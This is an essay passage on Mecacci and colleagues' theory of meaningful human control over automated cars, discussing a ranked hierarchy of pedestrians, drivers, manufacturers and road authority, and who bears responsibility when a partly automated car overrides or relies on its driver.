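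Designers could make automated cars imitate human drivers, including their habit of speeding. Unelected programmers would then decide which laws cars may break, which would take moral control away from people. Alternatively, regulators could make people behave more like machines, for example with speed limiters in ordinary cars or devices that buzz to warn pedestrians. This would also take moral control away from people, by limiting their freedom to decide how to act, and pedestrians would bear this burden although they never chose to have automated cars around them.

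The remaining option is to keep a human driver for difficult situations, as partial automation does. This restores the driver's operational control, but not their moral control if they cannot use it in time. Mecacci and colleagues also warn that manufacturers could transfer responsibility to drivers through contracts with conditions that drivers can hardly meet.

Their solution is to stop treating human control and automation as opposites. They describe a zebra crossing with four levels of people whose reasons matter, from lowest to highest: pedestrians, drivers, manufacturers, and the road authority, which represents the law and society. The system should respond to the lowest level whose reasons are compatible with those of every level above it. The car therefore stops for a pedestrian who is crossing lawfully, even if its driver wants to keep going. If a pedestrian blocks the road just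 to annoy people, the driver may honk or steer carefully around them, but the car will still prevent the driver from hitting them.

The proposal answers the theoretical part of the dilemma. A car can serve a pedestrian's reasons without the pedestrian operating it, so automation does not have to take moral control away from everyone. The ranking also protects pedestrians, who have the most to lose. But it takes control away from drivers whenever drivers conflict with the levels above them, and someone still has to decide what the higher levels require. Mecacci and colleagues accept that their theory does not determine which values should come first.

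Giving pedestrians some control is less useful as a repair for existing Level 2 cars. The car has to recognise who is crossing and whether they are doing so lawfully, and a car that cannot recognise a standing lorry is unlikely to do this reliably. Mecacci and colleagues suggest that physical barriers and better road design could make the task easier. Pedestrians would also have to understand their role, and Mecacci and colleagues leave open whether they could, or how much training they would need.

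The ranking also determines whose reasons the car should follow, but not who is responsible for a mistake. If a car wrongly detects a pedestrian, overrides the driver's command to continue, and is hit by the vehicle behind, blaming the driver would repeat the original problem. The proposal is a fair solution only if the manufacturer becomes responsible whenever the car overrides its driver.

We can already apply one part of the theory to Level 2. Mecacci and colleagues would bring the driver back into the loop only if no other arrangement could better provide meaningful human control. A manufacturer that relies on the driver to notice the lorry would therefore have to explain why it did not lower the system's top speed, or make the car slow down whenever the system could not tell whether the lane was clear. If either change was cheap and effective, the manufacturer would have little justification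 for relying on a driver who has two seconds to act.
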